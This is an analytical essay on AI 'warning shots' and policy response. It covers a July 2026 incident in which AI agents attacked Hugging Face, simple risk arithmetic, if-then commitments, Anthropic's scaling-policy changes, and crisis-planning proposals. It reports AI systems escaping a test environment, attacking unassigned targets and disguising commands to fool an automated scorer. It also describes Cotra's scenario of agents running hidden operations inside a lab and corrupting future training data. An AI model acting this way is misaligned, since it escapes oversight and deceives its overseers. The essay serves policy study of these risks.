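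Kingdon's account is the best support for the strict version. If people have to start from nothing after the alarm, public interest will probably fade before they finish, as it did with ozone in the early 1980s. But the proposal does not have to be a finished remedy. In 1987 negotiators had a schedule of cuts and a way of enforcing it through trade, and they left companies to work out the chemistry. A law could similarly require AI developers to show that a model will not evade its monitors before training a larger one, even though nobody yet knows how to show this reliably. If developers never learned how, the law would halt the training of larger models.

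The same mechanism can attach a proposal to the wrong event. One example in the supplement is the attacks of September 11, 2001, on the United States by terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan. Some members of the American government already wanted to remove Saddam Hussein from power in Iraq, and in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, although the country had not taken part in the attacks. The invasion did little about the danger the attacks had revealed, so it was not a response in the sense that matters here. The same attacks also led American regulators to order airlines to fit stronger cockpit doors, which cost far less and did address that danger.

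Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that politicians might use a small disaster caused by a fairly weak AI to ban superintelligence, if people in several governments have prepared for it. The ban would fit the event that prompted it better than the Iraq war did, if the disaster really was evidence about more capable systems. But people with other proposals can use the same disaster, including AI companies that want to build a stronger AI for defence.

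### Why July 2026 was different

Availability does not explain very well why the Hugging Face incident became a warning shot. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), an essay from August, lists several incidents from the previous nine months that should have caused similar alarm:

| Incident | What the AI did | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking by a Chinese state group, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025 | Did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several successful operations | Front-page news, then a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing |
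| Attacks on nine Mexican government agencies, December 2025 to February 2026 | Did about 75 per cent of the work in thefts of hundreds of millions of records | Little coverage |
| Tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, disclosed in April 2026 | Broke out of a test environment and posted on public web pages without instruction | Little notice of a passage deep in a 244-page document |
| The JadePuffer ransomware operation, reported on July 1, 2026 | Carried out an attack from start to finish | Coverage in a few specialist outlets |

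In another case from Mexico, reported by the security company Dragos in May, hackers who had broken into a large city's water utility had no plan to attack its physical equipment. Claude found the control systems on its own, identified them as a valuable target and planned a route to them.

Much the same responses were available throughout this period. After the Mythos disclosure in April, for example, other developers could have sealed their tests better and watched their agents more closely, and politicians could have written to the companies to ask what they were doing. They mostly waited until the summer. On August 3, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Sam Altman for a briefing. The same day, 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records.

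The essay attributes this to attention. The July break-in made a good story, and OpenAI itself stressed how serious it was. The news about Mexico came from security companies that few politicians follow, and Anthropic never published a prominent report on the case. The essay concludes that people who want warnings to succeed need to work on how they present them.

That is probably right but incomplete, because the July incident was also a different kind of evidence. People had chosen the targets in the attacks by the Chinese group and on the Mexican agencies, so the hackers were the obvious culprits. Criminals were behind JadePuffer, and Mythos had left its test environment without attacking anyone. In July, models attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, and the victim had already publicly reported the crime. Investigators had one well-known American company to question. LawAI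 (2026), a legal research institute, noted that the disclosures from Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute also came within weeks of OpenAI's.

Because so many things changed at once, we cannot tell how much of the reaction was due to attention. Attention does seem to explain the timing better than the strict version does, because the available responses had changed so little. Availability matters more in explaining what happened next. Officials quickly took the steps already open to them, such as writing letters and opening inquiries, but four months later Congress had still not created any new authority over AI developers. Given how long the ozone treaty took, four months is too short a time to conclude that Congress never will.

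### When the storyteller has an interest

If an AI company gives a warning force by telling people that it matters, the company also gains some influence over what they think went wrong. Klonick made this argument a week after OpenAI's announcement. She borrowed the term "criti-hype" from the historian of technology Lee Vinsel, who uses it for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about its products. Her example was OpenAI's account of models too powerful to contain, and she noted that the company would soon sell shares to the public. OpenAI even gave Hugging Face access to the same models' defensive abilities through a programme. Klonick thought OpenAI had made the best of a crisis, not that it had staged the break-in.

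She worries that people who accept this story will regulate the machine when they should regulate the company, and that a poor choice would be hard to reverse. She compares it with the rules that led to cookie notices on websites, which have survived although few people think they work well. On Kingdon's account the danger is greater, because whatever proposal is ready when a window opens has an advantage. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act presented it the day after OpenAI's announcement, so they can hardly have designed it around the details of the incident.

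Klonick wrote four weeks before the findings about the agents' deception came out, and those findings make it harder to treat the models' behaviour as hype. OpenAI may have benefited from describing its models as dangerous, but the description may also have been accurate. The findings weaken Klonick's diagnosis more than her case for the measures she prefers, since independent audits of testing would be useful whether the main problem lies in the company or in its models.

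### Who decides that nothing can be done

Another weakness of the strict version is that people who control a response can stop a warning from counting as one. A company could do this to a warning about its own product by declining to look for an alternative. In 1975 DuPont warned that restricting CFCs would be very costly, and a spokesman said more than 200,000 jobs depended on them. In the early 1980s the company stopped paying for research on replacements, which its future chief executive, Richard Heckert, later said could never have competed on price. By 1986 the industry had accepted that replacements were possible within five years. So for much of that decade, the availability of a response depended partly on DuPont's research budget.

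A defender can answer that a response should count as available if the actor could have prepared it with reasonable effort. Courts use a similar standard to decide whether somebody was negligent. This standard is sensible, but it requires outsiders to judge what a company could have done, and the company usually has most of the information. Even DuPont's European competitors, who knew the chemistry well, suspected in 1986 that it had made a secret breakthrough. If an AI company tells a regulator that a safeguard is impractical, the regulator will find it at least as hard to tell whether that is true.

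Governments can do the same thing by withholding authority. A legislature could refuse to let any agency stop a dangerous test, then later argue that the incident was no warning to the government because no agency had the power to act. Most people would say the legislature had ignored a warning.

The strict version also makes it easy to confuse whether a sign is true with whether it is useful. Both changed for the ozone warning in the early 1980s, when scientists lowered their estimates of the damage and DuPont gave up its search. Someone who heard only that the warning had weakened could not have known which change was meant. The lower estimates were a reason to worry less, but the end of the search was, if anything, a reason to worry more, because it left the world less able to cope if the estimates proved too low, as they did.

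## What the criterion does to estimates of AI risk

Some people think an AI catastrophe is unlikely because they expect alarming incidents to come first and governments to crack down in response. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, an EA Forum post by an employee of an AI safety organisation, describes this reasoning. The writer used to put the chance of an AI catastrophe at between 5 and 15 per cent, partly because they believed politicians and the public would crack down on AI companies once the danger became real. After the Hugging Face incident, the writer still expected that reaction but feared it could be "far, far too slow".

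Expecting warnings is a reason to lower an estimate of AI risk. How far to lower it depends on what has to happen after the alarming event to prevent the harm.

### From a warning to a lower risk

A warning averts a catastrophe only if an alarming event happens in time, the people who could respond recognise what it points to, they have a response that is ready and permitted, and the response works. The probability of all this is

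P(averted) = P(event in time) × P(recognised | event) × P(response ready | recognised) × P(response works | ready)

The vertical bar means "given", so each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have gone well.

In an invented example, the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if nobody responds to any warning. When a catastrophe is on its way, the four probabilities are 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5. Their product is 0.072, so warnings avert about 7 per cent of catastrophes and reduce the risk to about 18.6 per cent. Someone who assumed that every warning succeeds would expect warnings to avert 80 per cent of catastrophes and would estimate the risk at 4 per cent.

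The 18.6 per cent estimate does not depend on how "warning" is defined. The chance of a warning is 80 per cent on the separate-question view and only about 24 per cent (0.8 × 0.3) on the strict version, but a larger share of the strict version's warnings succeed. It is a mistake to combine the 80 per cent from the first view with the confidence in a response from the second. The strict version is useful for catching this mistake, even though it may be a poor definition.

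If the chance that a response is ready rises from 0.3 to 0.7, warnings avert 16.8 per cent of catastrophes and the risk falls to 16.6 per cent. The chance of success is a product of probabilities, so it rises most when extra percentage points are added to the smallest of them. Ten more points of readiness would raise the chance of success from 7.2 to 9.6 per cent, while ten more points on the chance of an event would raise it only to 8.1 per cent. On these figures, more warnings would do little to reduce the risk when responses are unlikely to be ready.

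The 20 per cent must exclude the effect of warnings, or the calculation counts them twice. Although expecting warnings lowers the estimate, receiving one usually raises it. Suppose the same kind of event also happens in 40 per cent of the cases where no catastrophe is coming. Once it happens, the chance that a catastrophe is coming rises from 20 per cent to 33 per cent. If people recognise the event, there is still only a 15 per cent chance that a response is ready and works, which leaves a risk of about 28 per cent. Someone who had counted on warnings should therefore be more worried after a recognised one. The EA Forum post describes this reaction.

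### Why the factors move together

Multiplying the four figures is correct only if each is conditional on the steps before it. People who estimate each step separately can get a result that is too high or too low.

Suppose the world is equally likely to be attentive or inattentive to AI risk. If it is attentive, the chances of recognition, readiness and success are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. If it is inattentive, they are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. The averages are the same as before, but warnings now avert 14.6 per cent of catastrophes, because a response is more likely to be ready when a warning is recognised. Recognising a warning can also lead people to develop a response, as it did with the ozone layer.

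An attentive world is probably safer to begin with, though. If the risk without warnings is 10 per cent there and 30 per cent in the inattentive world, the average is still 20 per cent, but warnings reduce it only to 18.5 per cent because almost all of their benefit goes to the attentive world, where the risk was already lower.

Early events usually involve weak systems and convince few people, while late ones are convincing but leave little time to respond. If people recognise early events with a probability of 0.3 and late ones with a probability of 0.9, while responses work with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 respectively, the averages are again unchanged but the chance of success falls to 4.3 per cent.

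| Assumption | Share of catastrophes that warnings avert | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Every warning succeeds | 80% | 4% |
| The four original figures | 7.2% | 18.6% |
| A response is ready with probability 0.7 | 16.8% | 16.6% |
| Attentive and inattentive worlds, equally dangerous | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Attentive and inattentive worlds, the inattentive one three times as dangerous | 7.6% | 18.5% |
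| Early events unconvincing, late ones too late | 4.3% | 19.1% |

Nobody knows the real figures, and someone with more faith in governments could use much higher ones. But if the chance of an event is 0.8, the estimate falls from 20 per cent to 4 per cent only if every other factor is 1.

### Waiting for a better warning

The LessWrong post with eight criteria for a successful warning shot advises policymakers not to wait for one, because each kind of event it considers is likely to fail at least one of them. Investigators might never establish that AI had helped to cause a pandemic, since they still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. Military drones have spread so gradually that people have got used to them. After an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, people would probably demand better AI to defend the grid. These are good reasons to doubt that such events would lead to limits on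 AI development, but the post left autonomous AI systems that escape human control for later work. The Hugging Face incident was much closer to such an escape than to a pandemic.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside researchers who investigated the incident, considers it a major warning shot that may also be the last. In an interview about the investigation, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, she said it "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get" for loss of control. The agents did very sophisticated things but made hardly any effort to hide them from people. In at least 96 of the transcripts her team examined, the agents disguised commands, but they did so to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

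Cotra expects later agents to pay more attention to humans. They might run a hidden operation inside an AI company, using its computers and corrupting the training data of future models, without attacking an outsider who would report it. If models also stop reasoning in English, investigators may have to ask another AI what happened, with no way to check its answer. In August she thought agents would probably be able to set up such an operation within six months.

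If she is right, people will be less likely to recognise an event the more serious it is, whereas those who wait for a bigger warning expect the opposite. Better monitoring could reduce this effect. But investigators were lucky that Hugging Face published a report, and they would not have one from an outside company if an incident were purely internal.

Cotra concludes that people should develop remedies now, while they have more time than they will later. She would like developers to remove training tasks that reward cheating, instead of leaving them in and punishing the agents that get caught. She would also like developers to publish their training principles and let outside experts check whether they are followed. She doesn't think these measures would be enough. She also worries about responses that are ready but wrong. People in Washington have suggested to her that developers punish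 the model, and others want to stop testing models for hacking ability. She thinks the agents cheated in large part because they had been punished for failing at impossible tasks.

Others expect more incidents and think repetition will help. *On Using Crises to Shift Political Will for AI* argues that people accept a costly policy once they have felt the harm it addresses. Its examples include London's deadly smog, which led to the Clean Air Act, and the thalidomide scandal, which led to stricter testing of new drugs. The United States still has no law requiring companies that make DNA to order to check for dangerous sequences, although the idea has almost unanimous support. The essay argues that this is partly because no bioterrorist has recently exploited the gap. It also suggests that the public would have demanded far more if the agents had broken into a hospital or an airport instead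 of Hugging Face.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, makes a similar comparison with chemicals, aviation and nuclear power, where governments eventually stepped in when companies failed to regulate themselves. It thinks regulation will become more likely if the incidents continue and AI companies cannot show that they are in control. Some signs of this appeared in September. *AI #185* describes a rush of people publicly admitting that they thought AI might kill everyone, which grew much larger after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and raised the alarm. The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

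How much repetition helps depends on why the earlier warnings failed. In the original example, an event, once it happens, has a 9 per cent chance of leading to a successful response (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5). If five events happen instead of one, and their chances are independent, the risk falls to about 14 per cent. But whatever prevents a response to the first event, such as a regulator's lack of authority, may also prevent a response to the fifth. If a response is either ready for all five events or for none, the risk falls only to 16 per cent, and further events could not bring it below 15.2 per cent.

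People who count on repeated incidents are therefore assuming that each incident makes a response more available. The bill to ban superintelligence is some evidence for this, but by December Congress had passed nothing. The essay on crises also concedes that if AI advances much faster than the economy adopts it, the problems may not become visible until it is too late.

### Deciding on the response beforehand

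An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to take a specified precaution if an AI model turns out to have a specified ability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, calls such an ability a tripwire in his primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The developer also promises to delay releasing the model, or even developing it, if the precaution is not ready.

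The primer's main example of a tripwire is a model's ability to advise a non-expert well enough to give him a substantial chance of building and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model can do this must ensure that even a determined user cannot get the advice and that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights. Until it can do both, it should not release the model or even store it. Since no one can safely test this ability directly, developers use easier tests, such as biology questions, and can leave a margin by acting when a model comes close to the tripwire.

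Such a commitment could turn a test result into a usable warning, because the developer has chosen both the sign and the response before either is needed. People who disagree about when the danger will arrive can also cooperate on it, since it gives those who expect the danger next year a precaution next year, while requiring little more than some testing if the danger never arrives, as others expect.

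Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies and that such policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

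In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. Anthropic (2026) reported that the old policy had worked in some respects. It had led the company to build filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 the company had activated stricter safeguards for some of its models. But the tripwires were much less clear than the company had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

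Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Governments moved slowly, and the company decided it might be unable to meet the highest safety levels alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It sets nonbinding public goals and requires regular reports on the risks.

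Firstpost reports that Anthropic would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause" when development got ahead of its safeguards, and that the company cited stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thought the company had basically replaced hard commitments with its own judgement, though he preferred that it admit this openly rather than quietly break its commitments. Anthropic updated the policy again in May.

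If-then commitments have survived as company policies and influenced legislation, but the promise to stop, which mattered most for readiness, has proved fragile. The problem with the biology tests was recognizing when a model had crossed a tripwire, and a tripwire is not much use if nobody can tell. The retreat from pausing fits the race model, in which a developer loses by stopping alone. Companies still sometimes stop on bad results, as OpenAI did in September when it shelved a model that had failed its alignment tests, but they decide case by case.

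### Planning for crises that nobody can predict

If-then commitments mostly cover what a developer does before something goes wrong. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found that developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention and offer little if it fails. The policies contain clear triggers for stricter safeguards, but each trigger deals with one kind of hazard inside one company. One case he says they leave out is a model that copies itself out of a company but fails to improve itself further, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. Companies, cloud providers and governments would then have to work out who does what, perhaps without ever having discussed it before.

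Mengesha argues that companies have little reason to fill this gap. Everyone would benefit from a better joint response, but the companies would bear the cost of slowing down or keeping staff and equipment in reserve. Vague plans also leave them more room to bargain with regulators. Uncertainty further discourages cooperation. In laboratory games about climate change, players who would have paid to avoid a disaster stopped cooperating when they did not know the exact threshold for disaster. AI developers are similarly unsure about their own thresholds and about what their rivals would do.

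Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan saying what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and organise regular exercises. Companies might post bonds and lose the money if they failed to act as promised. Mengesha acknowledges that they could file impressive plans they did not intend to carry out, and that a full registry could create false confidence. But even a basic registry might have helped in July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face were in touch for days before either knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

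A registry needs scenarios, and governments have often prepared for the wrong ones. Influenza topped Britain's list of pandemic risks for years, but the country's plans did not cover a disease that people without symptoms could spread. In the United States, 12 of the 15 scenarios used to draw up one national list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism. In their August paper on capability-based planning, Mengesha and colleagues therefore chose scenarios for variety, regardless of likelihood. They covered four classes of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each class, they picked three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intends the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations.

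One study rated government capabilities against a range of scenarios, then ranked which ones a government should acquire first under different strategies. It defined a capability as something a government can do to a particular target, such as cutting off computing power. One strategy favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without doing serious harm, and another insures only against the worst cases. Under nearly all the strategies, the top two capabilities were mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries. A government could therefore start on these two before settling how likely the various dangers are.

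Coordination often helped but was rarely decisive. When the researchers counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis without severe side effects, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, and containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32 per cent. In a scenario about winning the race to AGI, none of the rated capabilities was indispensable. The researchers suggested that their list may be missing a capability, or that an emergency response may be the wrong way to address that problem. They did not insist on the exact ranking because they had rated so few capabilities.

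A tentative finding suggests that some loss-of-control scenarios require 12 capabilities at once. If each capability has an independent 90 per cent chance of being ready, the chance that all 12 are ready is only 28 per cent. To raise it to about 70 per cent, each would need a 97 per cent chance of being ready. Raising readiness in the product formula from 0.3 to 0.7, as in the invented example, looks like a single improvement but might mean improving 12 capabilities that already work fairly well.

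Exercises are one way to find out which warnings have no available response. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two in April and June 2025, both about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes the first, held at a symposium in Washington. Participants played foreign governments and American agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department. They began with ambiguous intelligence about the company, then had to deal with signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had developed AGI.

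One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that "there is nothing in place—no plan, no manual", and doubted that anyone could write a plan that covered every threat. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded from the two exercises that monitoring and response lagged well behind what AI systems could do. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also saw a gap in understanding between AI companies and researchers, who were arguing about the details of loss of control, and the many policymakers who did not know what it was. This evidence is impressionistic, since it consists of organisers' and players' interpretations of two role-playing sessions. But it suggests that in 2025 some of the people who would have to recognise a warning did not know enough to do so.

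### Preparation as an excuse

Critics of this planning fear that it gives people a respectable reason to do nothing now. A company can say that it will stop when a model crosses a line, and then move the line. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* considers what commitments someone would have written in 2020. One plausible trigger for a pause was an AI that behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' goals. Because models have since done or nearly done such things, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that companies should pause now, as they would have promised to. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* suggested that countries agree to halt dangerous AI once it reached certain red lines. One commenter described that plan as racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop.

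A defender can answer that people in 2020 had only a vague idea of what AI deception would look like. A model that pretends to agree with its trainers in a laboratory test may be less dangerous than the one they had in mind. If so, changing the trigger may be a sign of learning. Stopping in 2020 would also have prevented years of research on real models. This answer is reasonable, but a company that wanted to avoid stopping would give it too.

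In the invented example, waiting for a warning leaves people at greater risk than acting now. Suppose the response has a 50 per cent chance of working whenever people try it. If they use it now, the risk falls from 20 per cent to 10. If they wait for a warning, it falls only to 18.6, or to 16.6 with better preparation. Waiting can still be right if the response is very expensive and the danger may not be real, because in most cases people who wait will never have to pay for it. But someone who recommends waiting should be willing to defend the extra risk of 6.6 to 8.6 percentage points, and should not describe waiting as the cautious choice.

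Preparation and early action also work well together. If a modest safety measure today cut the risk from 20 to 15 per cent, good preparation for warnings would cut it further, to about 12.5 per cent. Mengesha makes the same point without numbers. He thinks prevention still deserves priority, and he rejects waiting for a crisis to create the missing institutions.

Whether a commitment is an excuse depends largely on what it requires when the evidence is unclear. When Anthropic could not tell whether its models had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. A regulator could make that the rule, so that a developer would have to show that its model was still below the threshold to avoid them.
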